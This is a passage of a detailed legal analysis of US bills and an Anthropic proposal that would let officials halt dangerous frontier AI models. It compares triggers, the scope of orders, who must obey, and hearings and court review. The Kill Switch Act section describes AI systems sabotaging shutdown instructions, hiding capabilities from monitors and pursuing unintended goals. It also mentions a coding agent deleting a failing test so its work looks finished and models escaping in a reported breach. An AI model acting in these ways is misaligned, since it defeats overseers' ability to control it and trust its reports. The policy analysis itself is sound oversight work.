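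The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary who published none wouldn't have to include an assessment. A provisional order needs no technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official.

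Some of the evidence would come from referrals by the licensed evaluators. Their test differs slightly from the Secretary's, because they first ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might therefore not refer a dangerous but very useful model. The Secretary can act without a referral, and section 8 does not mention benefits.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain an evaluator. For smaller developers, the Secretary would rely more on the companies' own incident reports. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on the bill, warns that there may be too few evaluators to do the work on time. It also reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he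 thinks private audits alone are inadequate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: after an incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, which is broader than the bill's text. Four kinds of event count:

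- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

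The Secretary has to wait for an incident, but the threshold is very low, since three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Read literally, the definition covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished, because the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. The order must be "proportionate" to the incident, so the Secretary presumably wouldn't shut down a whole model over a deleted test, but would still have the power to order a lesser measure.

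All four exclude events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. The exclusion is sensible because without it, developers would have a reason not to look for problems. But it could lead to disputes in a case like the Hugging Face breach, which reportedly began in an internal test. OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was testing, and the government that the testing ended when the models got out.

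### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The article appeared two days before Commerce stopped two of his company's own. The accompanying policy paper, the *Advanced AI Framework* by Anthropic (2026), offers lawmakers several options and does not commit to one. In the option for agency review, the agency looks for four violations:

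1. The developer has not completed and published the required safety documents or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

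The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Three of the violations concern the quality of the checking rather than the danger of the model. They are comparatively easy to prove, because an agency can show that a report is missing without settling what the model can do. The fourth has a serious weakness if lawmakers also adopt the safeguard that the framework calls "cabined discretion", under which the agency may not act on its own assessment of risk. The agency must then rely on a finding of danger by the developer or an evaluator the developer engaged, and if both wrongly clear the model, it can do nothing. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for lenient evaluators and suggests assigning highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

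The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is narrower. According to CNA, it would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits the framework's fourth risk category, automated AI research, and requires "imminent" rather than "significant" risk. Bullock calls the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which seems fair on this point because the House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

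### Whether an agency or a judge should give the order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary gives the order and the developer may challenge it afterwards, so the model stays offline while the two sides argue. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce has to persuade a federal judge first, and the model stays online in the meantime.

One reason to let an agency decide is that it can act quickly. Lutnick's letter ended customers' access to Fable in one evening, and if a model really is helping someone attack hospitals, a week of legal briefs could allow serious harm. Commerce also has an office that tests models, whereas a judge would have to choose between rival experts on a subject that few judges know. A further reason is that some of the evidence may be classified.

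The argument for involving a judge is that the Secretary is a political appointee with power over a few very valuable companies. An official could stop a model because its maker had criticised the President, or because a competitor had better connections. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before the June order. Whatever the motive for that order, a company in Anthropic's position has good reason to want a neutral person to see the evidence first. The government would also have to set out its case in writing for the judge, which it did not do in Lutnick's letter.

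Speed is probably the weaker argument, because judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when the danger is urgent. The Anthropic framework suggests another compromise, in which provisional remedies take effect in an emergency and expire after a set period unless a court upholds them. That is fairly close to the FRONTIER Act's provisional order. The main difference is that the House bill lets the Secretary make a provisional order final without asking a judge, so the developer has to sue to challenge it.

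A judge can't protect against the opposite kind of favouritism, where Commerce leaves a friendly company's dangerous model alone, because courts can't act until somebody brings a case. As CNA describes Anthropic's draft, no other federal agency could step in either.

### The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause

The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act is meant to stop the government from using another law to avoid section 8's requirements. It covers any federal action that has the "purpose or effect" of limiting a developer's work on a frontier model and that the government took wholly or in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an action is unenforceable if it doesn't follow section 8, and the developer can ask the federal district court in Washington to block it. No other law authorizes such an action unless it expressly refers to section 8.

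The words "purpose or effect" and "conditioning" make the clause broad. It could apply to a licence requirement that merely makes a release impractical, or to a demand for safety commitments in return for access.

The clause is weak because it depends on the reason for the action. Suppose Commerce sent another letter like the one in June and cited only foreign military intelligence. The developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, perhaps from officials' public remarks about cyber weapons. Commerce could also say it was worried about something less than a catastrophe, and then the clause would not apply. An official with weak evidence of danger would have more laws to choose from than one with strong evidence, which the sponsors cannot have intended.

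The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced on the same day and doesn't mention section 8. If Congress passed both as written, a Homeland Security shutdown order based on imminent catastrophic risk would appear to be unenforceable, though one based only on a past incident might still be enforceable.

Anthropic's draft has a similar bar on other agencies. CNA doesn't mention that this bar is limited to one kind of reason, as the FRONTIER Act's is, so it may be wider. Anthropic was the target of the June order, so it would benefit directly from a wider bar.

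### A worked example: a model that helps hackers but has caused no incident

Suppose a developer gave the required notice and released a model a month ago, and independent testers then measured how much it helps with hacking. They gave 200 people with some programming experience a day to break into a practice network. Of the 100 who had the model, 30 succeeded, compared with 10 of the 100 who had only a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. Nobody has traced a real attack to the model.

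| Proposal | Does the model meet the trigger? | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | Probably, if its safeguards are weak | How easily users get past the safeguards; why the risk is one to national security |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Not on this test alone | A plausible route to a single incident of the required size; signs that the risk is present or impending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | A covered incident outside testing |
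| Anthropic framework | Only if the developer or its evaluator calls the remaining risk significant | That conclusion, with the safeguards taken into account |
| Anthropic's October draft, per CNA | Probably not | Much the same as for the FRONTIER Act, in a form that would persuade a judge |

The Senate bill fits this evidence best because the testers measured exactly what its baseline requires. They found that the model tripled the success rate. The review would then depend on the safeguards. If the 30 people had used a version without them, the result would show what the model can do, but not how much help the public could get from it with the safeguards in place.

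Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need evidence about the worst case, such as a test in which the model found a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals or banks use. A tripled success rate is not enough, because it is an average over many small break-ins, and most break-ins cost far less than $1 billion. To show that the risk was impending, the Secretary might cite a working jailbreak that is publicly available, or intelligence that a particular group was using the model to prepare an attack. The Secretary could perhaps issue a provisional order on weaker evidence and use the 45 days to look for the rest.

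Under the AI Kill Switch Act, intelligence about a planned attack would not be enough to prohibit a model. If the attack went ahead, it would have to cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, unless the model had also hidden something, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own.

### Whether "imminent" comes too late

The example shows why a requirement of imminence worries people who want the power to be effective. The best evidence that a cyberattack is impending is often the start of the attack, and by then an order to the developer may achieve little. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because an order has to come before release, when nobody outside the company has used the model and there is likely to be little evidence of an impending disaster.

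The argument against a lower bar is that it would invite political use. Every frontier model helps with hacking to some degree, so an official who needed to find only a "significant" risk could find one in almost any model and choose which company to pursue. To guard against this, the Anthropic framework proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards.

The worry is mainly about discretion, and a low bar can leave little of it. The Senate bill set a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act, but it required the Under Secretary to apply a standard test and rubric and to send the rubric to Congress. A high bar with an unclear word in it can be easier to abuse. However, a published test can go out of date quickly, and an emergency power exists partly for dangers that no test anticipated.

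*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed moving the decision much earlier. Developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026). Independent testing would follow, and the government could block models found unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

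The waiting period would not require a finding of danger, and the thresholds would require the developer to show that it may proceed. Both are closer to licensing than to a prohibition order, and go well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated six weeks earlier. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the proposals as a minimum. Casar considers them inadequate and, as Common Dreams reports, renewed his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

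David Sacks, who now co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would get rules that keep smaller rivals out. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post, in which he argued that the fixed costs of compliance are affordable for big labs but not for the many small, customised models inside businesses. This is a reasonable objection to testing every model, but it has less force against the FRONTIER Act's evaluator requirement, which exempts companies below $5 billion in revenue. The power to issue emergency orders also imposes no costs on a small developer unless the Secretary uses it.

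Sacks had made a different argument in a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission because they lead the field. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests he is partly right. But a voluntary delay doesn't bind competitors, and Amodei, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, answers that only a legal mandate can "ensure universal compliance".

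Sacks also disputed the independence of METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If he is right about the ties, they matter most under the Anthropic framework, where an evaluator's conclusion could decide whether the agency may act. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the industry before Commerce licensed them, and the Secretary could still act against a model that an evaluator had approved.

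## Writing the order: which model, which acts and which people it covers

Once an official has made the required finding, the order has to specify which model it covers, what the developer must stop doing with it, and who else must stop. If the order only forbids "deployment" of "version 5", the developer can release a slightly altered version 5.1, and a cloud company that resells the model can argue that it isn't deploying anything. The 2024 Senate bill leaves most of these questions to its definitions. The FRONTIER Act has detailed rules about the order itself, which are mostly better, though some have loopholes.

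### What counts as deployment

Under the U.S. Senate bill, only a developer can deploy a model. Deploying means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a model "outside the custody of the developer", and it includes publishing the weights.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines deploying a frontier model as making it available in commerce to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition doesn't mention who deploys the model, and it excludes access that a third party receives mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

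The word "custody" fits internet services poorly. When a company sells API access, the model stays on its servers and users receive only the answers. A developer could therefore argue that it has given nobody access to a model outside its custody, much as critics of the June export order argued that answering a prompt exports nothing. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would mean that the bill didn't cover the way most people use frontier models and that the words "otherwise provide access" added very little. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem, since an API plainly makes a model available for use.

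Neither definition covers a company's own use of its model, but the FRONTIER Act also lets an order suspend development and internal use. The Act doesn't define either term, but the Secretary can name both in the same order, so the boundary between them rarely matters.

Storage is a more serious omission. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. Suppose a company has shelved a dangerous model and keeps the weights on a badly protected server. The Secretary could find that this poses a catastrophic risk, but would have trouble ordering the company to move or delete the weights.

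New wording might fill that gap. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add provisions on model containment after the Hugging Face breach.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower because it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast reports that training must also have cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and that the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A newly released model has no earnings from the previous year. Unless officials treated it as a new version of an older system, Homeland Security could not shut it down in its first weeks, when people would still be discovering what it could do.

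### Restricting only part of a deployment

Under the Senate bill, the Under Secretary "may prohibit deployment", and the bill lists no milder option. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access, or for as long as specified safeguards are missing.

The Secretary could, for example, forbid a developer to publish the weights but allow it to keep running the API. The Secretary could also exempt a list of approved organisations from an order, as Lutnick eventually did for Mythos 5.

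An order that prohibits deployment only while safeguards are missing has a practical advantage, because the developer can resume service as soon as it has installed them, without waiting for the Secretary to lift the order. But the order has to describe the safeguard precisely, preferably by specifying a test and a pass mark. An order that merely required "effective" safeguards would lead to arguments about whether a fix like Anthropic's new classifier was good enough.

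Restrictions by purpose are probably the hardest to enforce. A security team and a criminal both start by asking a model to find flaws in a program, and the developer sees the same request from each.

### Why a name or version number is not enough

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two products built on the same model, so an order that named only Mythos would have led to a dispute over whether it also covered Fable. An official could identify the model by its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file of weights. A hash identifies the file exactly, but changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the order might not cover the altered model.

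The FRONTIER Act deals with this by extending an order to any model that someone makes by modifying the weights of the named one. It gives five examples:

- fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples
- reinforcement learning, which is training by rewarding good answers
- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory
- pruning, which removes weights that contribute little
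- merging, which combines the weights with those of another model

This rule covers even a merged model that contains only a trace of the prohibited one. It also covers a version that the developer has retrained to refuse every dangerous request, which may be the repair the government wanted. The rule applies "unless the order provides otherwise", so a careful Secretary would include an exception for repaired versions that pass a test. Without one, the developer would have to get the order lifted before releasing the safer model.

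The rule also doesn't cover the model from which the prohibited one was made. Developers usually train a general base model and then fine-tune it into a product. If an order names only the product, the base model isn't a modification of it, because the base model came first. The developer could fine-tune the base model again in a slightly different way and argue that the result isn't a modification of the prohibited model either. The Secretary can prevent this by naming the base model too, in the original order or in a later amendment, which the bill allows. The finding should be no harder to make for the base model, because it usually has fewer safeguards than the product.

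The Senate bill has no rule on modified models, so a judge would have to decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a different one. The bill defines a covered model as "a type of" AI model, which might help the government argue that close variants count as the same model, but that wording would be a weak basis for a prison sentence.

### Models trained on the prohibited model's outputs

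A rule about weights doesn't prevent distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities. The FRONTIER Act therefore extends an order to any model that someone develops after the developer receives the order and trains "in substantial part" on the prohibited model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers it computes while working on a request).

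The bill doesn't define "in substantial part". The phrase appears twice more in section 8, once about a federal agency's reasons for acting and once about a developer's grounds for a repeat application, but neither use helps with measuring training data. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan leaves out the rule on derived models.

Suppose a developer trains a new model on 15 trillion words of ordinary text and then on 3 billion words of programming solutions that the prohibited model wrote. The solutions make up 0.02 per cent of all the training data, which is hardly a substantial share. But they might make up 90 per cent of the last stage of training, and that stage might be where the new model learned to find software flaws.

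Investigators could instead repeat the last stage without those solutions and measure how much worse the resulting model was at hacking. This seems the most sensible approach, since the rule is meant to stop the dangerous ability from reappearing. But it requires the developer's data and a lot of computing power, and the bill doesn't require a court to prefer it.

So a court could apply the phrase in extreme cases. The rule covers a model that a developer trained mainly to imitate the prohibited one, but not a model that accidentally picked up a little chatbot output from web text. Between these extremes, a developer could honestly not know whether its new model was legal, and a prosecutor who has to prove a wilful violation would probably not bring charges.

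The Secretary could avoid much of this difficulty by restricting what the developer may use the old model for. If an order forbade using it to produce training data, investigators would only have to show that the developer had done so, without calculating a share. Such an order wouldn't cover answers the developer had already collected, but the rule on derived models does, because it requires only the new model to come after the order.

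A prohibited model can also help build its successor in ways the rule doesn't cover. If it writes the new model's training program, the new model hasn't been trained on its outputs in the ordinary sense. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's revision would impose disclosures and audits on developers that leave most of the work of building a new model to AI systems. The Secretary could at least use those disclosures to decide which successors to examine and, if they were dangerous, name in an order.

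### Who has to obey

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of both (an assign is someone to whom a company has transferred its rights). It also binds anyone else who has "actual notice" of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with one of them in the forbidden activity.

The bill's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting mistake. Legal definitions usually cover both direct control and control through an intermediary. The bill mentions only control through an intermediary, so a subsidiary that the developer owns directly isn't an affiliate under the literal wording. The order would still bind a subsidiary that knew about it and helped the developer, but the government would have to prove both.

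The wording about acting in concert closely follows the federal rule on whom an injunction binds. Courts have generally read that rule as covering people who help a defendant disobey, but not people who act independently. If they read the bill the same way, someone who knows about an order and dislikes it will be bound only if they are working with the developer or another company that the order binds.

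"Actual notice" means a person knows of the order, however they found out. Under the bill, the Secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones, so a business partner may depend on the developer or the Commerce Department to tell it about a provisional order.

The Senate bill gives the Under Secretary five days after finishing the review to notify the person seeking to deploy the model. It doesn't require notice to anyone else, but the ban in section 9 applies to every "person". Another developer that had obtained the model could therefore break the ban without knowing about it. It could face prison only if it acted knowingly, but the clause on daily fines doesn't mention knowledge.

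### Six hard cases

The table shows whether each activity would break a government order that prohibits all deployment of a model but doesn't mention internal use.

| Activity | 2024 Senate bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company keeps reselling access | Only if it is itself a frontier developer | Yes, if it knows of the order and works with the developer |
| A customer fine-tunes the model and releases the result | Unclear, because the result may be a new model | Only if the customer knows of the order and works with the developer |
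| Staff use the model inside the company | No | No, unless the order is extended to internal use |
| Selected partners try the model | Yes | Yes, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| A stranger hosts downloaded weights | No, unless the stranger fine-tunes them | No |
| A foreign developer serves US users | Yes, but only if it gave notice and went through a review | Yes, though it may ignore the order |

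If a developer defies a FRONTIER Act order, a cloud company that resells the model under a contract is very likely acting in concert with the developer. The outcome is less certain if the developer obeys but the cloud company refuses to stop, because the company then has no disobedient developer to act in concert with. The government might still argue that the contract made the company the developer's assign.

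The Senate bill defines deployment as an action by "a" frontier developer, not necessarily the one that developed the model in question. Google trains frontier models of its own, so on a literal reading it could break the ban by reselling a competitor's banned model. An ordinary hosting company could legally resell the same model, because nothing it does counts as deployment under the bill. The sponsors can't have wanted to treat the two companies differently.

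When a customer fine-tunes the model, the FRONTIER Act clearly covers the modified model, but it doesn't bind a customer who has a copy of the weights and works alone. This gap doesn't matter if the customer used the developer's own fine-tuning service, because the developer still hosts the modified model and has to switch it off. The Senate bill explicitly treats anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model as a developer, so it covers the customer, but it may not cover the modified model.

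The Secretary may not be able to name the independent customer in a separate order. Section 8 allows orders only against a frontier developer, meaning an entity that trained a frontier model with more than the threshold amount of computation. The bill counts the original training run when deciding whether a fine-tuned model is a frontier model, but it's less clear that a customer who fine-tuned the model for one day counts as having used all that computation itself.

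Neither bill treats employees' use of a model as deployment, because employees aren't a third party and the model hasn't left the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary add internal use to the order, but under the Senate bill a company could keep using a prohibited model for its own research indefinitely.

Whether a trial with selected partners counts as deployment depends on what the partners do with the model. If a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software, it is using the model, not evaluating it, so Anthropic has deployed it under the FRONTIER Act. A partner that mainly reports on how the model fails is evaluating it. In many trials partners do both, and developers would have a reason to call every early release an evaluation. The bill refers to the "primary purpose" of making the model available, which suggests that the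 developer's purpose counts, but a court should look at what the partners did with the model.

The Senate bill has no exception for evaluation, which makes the ban harder to evade. But a developer could also break the ban by sending a repaired model to an outside laboratory to check the repair. The developer could perhaps avoid this by inviting the testers to work on its premises, where the model would stay in its custody.

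Neither bill covers a stranger who hosts downloaded weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, someone who took a copy from a public website and never dealt with the developer isn't acting in concert with it, even if they know about the order. The Secretary can't issue a separate order against them either, because they didn't train the model. The Senate bill doesn't cover them because they aren't a developer, though, perversely, they would become one by fine-tuning the model to make it safer. Finding and deleting copies would be difficult in practice, but the government would also lack a legal basis for ordering most of their holders to stop.

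A foreign developer is easier to cover on paper than in practice. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which includes a company abroad that sells access to Americans. But an order takes effect only when the Secretary serves it on the developer, and section 8 has no special procedure for serving a company overseas. If that company has no staff or assets in the United States, it may ignore the order. The government's best chance is to act against its American partners, because a US cloud company that knowingly kept hosting the service would be acting in concert with it. This is much less effective if the foreign developer has published the weights and American companies host them independently.

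The Senate bill applies to models that are "accessible to users in the United States", wherever the developer is. But a review depends on the developer giving notice, so a foreign company that ignored the law would face fines but no prohibition, while an American competitor that obeyed it could have its model prohibited.

The same definition could also let an American developer keep selling a prohibited model abroad. If the developer reliably blocked users in the United States, it could argue that the bill no longer covered the model. Lutnick's export order would have done the opposite by letting Anthropic serve only Americans.

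### Two gaps in the 2024 Senate bill

The Senate bill doesn't expressly forbid a developer from releasing a model while the Under Secretary is reviewing it. The ban in section 9 covers only models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. A developer could send its notice and test results, wait for the Under Secretary to accept the notice, and release the model the next day.

A judge might infer from the bill's heading for this process, "Pre-Deployment Review", that the developer has to wait. That inference might support a fine or an injunction, but it couldn't support the criminal charge, because there would be no prohibition to violate on the day of release.

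Combined with the lack of a rule on modified models, this gap could make a prohibition fairly easy to avoid. Suppose the Under Secretary prohibits a model at the end of a 90-day review. The developer could then fine-tune it slightly, submit a notice for the "new" model and release that one during the next review. It could repeat this about four times a year. A judge might well recognize this as evasion, and the Commerce Department could close the gap with regulations on timing, but the bill doesn't require it to.

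The other gap concerns models already on the market. A review follows a notice from a person "seeking to deploy" a model, and a company that released its model last year is no longer seeking to deploy it. If the model came out before the law took effect, the company may never have given notice.

On the other hand, a model that is "accessible to users in the United States" sounds like one people can already use. Deployment also includes providing access, which a company with an API does every day. These arguments are fairly strong when a developer gives notice, releases the model during the review and then receives a prohibition, because each further day of service looks like a new act of deployment. They are weaker for a model that nobody ever submitted for review. They hardly apply to published weights, because the developer finished providing access when it posted the file.

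If the bill were revived, two short clauses could close both gaps. One would forbid release until the Under Secretary had decided or the 90 days had passed, and the other would let the Under Secretary review any covered model without waiting for a notice. The first would bring the scheme much closer to a licence, which may be why the bill's sponsors, who promised a presumption of approval, left it out.

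## Notice, hearing and court review of the order

In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its letter, without a hearing. A developer under a FRONTIER Act order could get a hearing within about 40 days and could later sue, but the courts could do very little for the first few weeks. The 2024 Senate bill would have let the developer ask officials to reconsider, but it contained nothing about court review.

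### Notice before the order

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer, hear its side and give it a chance to fix the problem. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets no minimum period for this, so a few hours might be enough. The Secretary can also skip all this by determining in writing that the risk is too imminent to wait. Since every emergency order depends on an imminent risk, a Secretary could make that claim in most cases. The developer would then get its chance to fix the problem "promptly" after the order, when the model is already offline.

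The order must describe what creates the risk, give a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. If a repair could remove the risk, the order must describe the repair. Anthropic complained in June that it had received no such details. Four congressional committees must receive a copy within three days, along with the Secretary's reasons for any decision to skip notice.

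### A worked timeline

The provisional order takes effect on the day it is served, which counts as day 0. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order ends on the earliest of day 45, the seventh day after the decision on a timely request, and the day the Secretary issues a final order.

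The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after the developer has received its hearing decision or let the ten days pass. The table assumes the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide.

| | No request | Request on day 1 | Request on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision due | None | Day 31 | Day 40 |
| Provisional order lapses if no final order follows | Day 45 | Day 38 | Day 45 |
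| Secretary can issue a final order | Days 11–44 | Days 31–37 | Days 40–44 |
| Final order lapses unless renewed | Days 101–134 | Days 121–127 | Days 130–134 |

It's unclear whether a final order issued on the day the provisional order lapses would be valid, so the table leaves that day out.

An early request can end the provisional order about a week sooner. A late one gives the developer more time to prepare but leaves the Secretary less time to act after the decision. If the request comes on day 10 and the decision on day 40, the Secretary has five days to act instead of seven because of the 45-day limit.

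Missing the 30-day deadline has little immediate consequence for the Secretary. The seven days start only with the decision, so after a request on day 1 the Secretary could wait until day 44, then decide and issue a final order the same day. The bill sets no penalty for the delay, and under *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) an agency doesn't usually lose its power to act by missing a statutory deadline. The 45-day limit is much stricter, because if the Secretary hasn't decided the developer's request by then, the provisional order expires and the Secretary can't issue a final one.

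The Secretary can renew the 90-day final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A final order issued on day 31 would need its first renewal before day 121, and that renewal could run to day 211.

If the Secretary forgets to renew an order, replacing it is difficult. The Secretary can make a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and can make a second provisional order against the same activity only on materially different facts. A newly discovered jailbreak would probably meet that condition, but reassessing the old evidence would not.

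### The hearing and the Secretary's burden

At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared that standard to probable cause for an arrest. If judges read the bill the same way, the Secretary wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

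That standard seems reasonable for an order lasting a few weeks, but the developer never gets a hearing on a more demanding one. The hearing covers the provisional order, and the Secretary can make the full finding afterwards, possibly on new evidence. The developer doesn't get a hearing on renewals either.

The Secretary must give the developer any technical assessment and "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no exception for classified material here, although it allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress. A Secretary whose case depended on an intercepted message would have to show it to the developer, perhaps through employees with security clearances, or defend the order without it. A judge might be reluctant to enforce this requirement literally.

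The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer, who need not be independent of the department. This is common in administrative law, although it looks unfair. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to both investigate a doctor and judge his case.

### Getting the order lifted

The developer can apply to the Secretary at any time to rescind all or part of the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must rescind the order if the developer has met the criteria in it, or if lifting the restriction would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk.

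For a developer with a working repair, applying may be faster than the hearing. If it installs a new classifier and applies on day 12, it should have an answer by day 26. But the bill places the burden of proof on the Secretary only at the hearing, so the developer would probably have to prove that the repair works. The application doesn't succeed automatically if the Secretary misses the deadline. After one refusal, the Secretary can reject later applications without much consideration unless they rest substantially on new facts.

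### When a court can step in

No court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. This may be the most important limit on the developer's rights in section 8. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions court review in Washington but omits this limit.

Lutnick's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under section 8, the Secretary could impose an order for 18 or 45 days and let it expire without issuing a final order. No court would then have the power to decide whether the evidence supported the first order.

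The exception for constitutional claims preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue that the whole procedure is unconstitutional. It's less clear whether the developer could argue that the Secretary used a valid procedure to punish it for its political views. A judge might well hear that argument too, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, as the Supreme Court explained in *Webster v. Doe* (1988).

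Once the order is final, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can. Either side then has 30 days to appeal the court's decision. A constitutional claim might be allowed in other federal courts, because the exception for such claims refers to any "court of the United States", so a company based in San Francisco could try to file there.

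Skipping the hearing could get the developer into court sooner, since the Secretary could issue a final order on day 11. But the Secretary could instead wait until day 44, and the developer would give up its only chance to see all the evidence while the Secretary had the burden of proof. Judges also often refuse to hear arguments that a company could have made to the agency but didn't.

Suing doesn't suspend the order. A judge can normally pause an agency's action if the company challenging it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, after weighing the harm to others and the public interest. Section 8 lets the court stay a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, this wording requires the developer to win its case before it can get temporary relief. A judge might accept a preliminary determination that the order is unlawful,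 but the wording is a serious obstacle.

### The "arbitrary and capricious" standard

The court can set aside a final order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". This is the usual American test for agency decisions. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave an explanation that connects that evidence to the decision. The judge doesn't decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

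Courts are especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, as the Supreme Court held in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste. A forecast of what an AI model might help criminals do is surely that kind of prediction. That deference would be harder to justify if the record showed that the Secretary had overruled the department's own AI experts.

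The developer has better prospects on two other points. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so the Secretary's reading of "imminent" would carry limited weight. An agency must also explain why it treats similar cases differently. If Anthropic repeated its June defence that other models could do the same things as Fable, the Secretary might have to explain why only one company's model was offline.

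A developer that wants to contest a final order should do so in this lawsuit, because the bill bars courts from re-examining the order's validity in a later enforcement case. After setting the schedule, a judge would have about 80 days before the order first expires. If the order lapsed before the judge ruled, the developer would face the same mootness problem that Legion faced after Lutnick withdrew his letter.

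### The 2024 Senate bill and ordinary administrative law

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Under Secretary would have notified the developer of a prohibition within five days of finishing the review, with an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary thought appropriate. The developer could have asked for another review, which would have taken priority over other work and had a 90-day limit. It could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would apparently have had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The appeal clause is badly drafted, and the 90 days could conceivably be the developer's deadline for appealing.

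Using both routes in turn could take 180 days, and the prohibition would presumably stay in force throughout. Neither route guarantees a hearing or gives the developer access to the government's evidence. But the developer would normally be waiting to release a new model rather than losing customers from an existing one.

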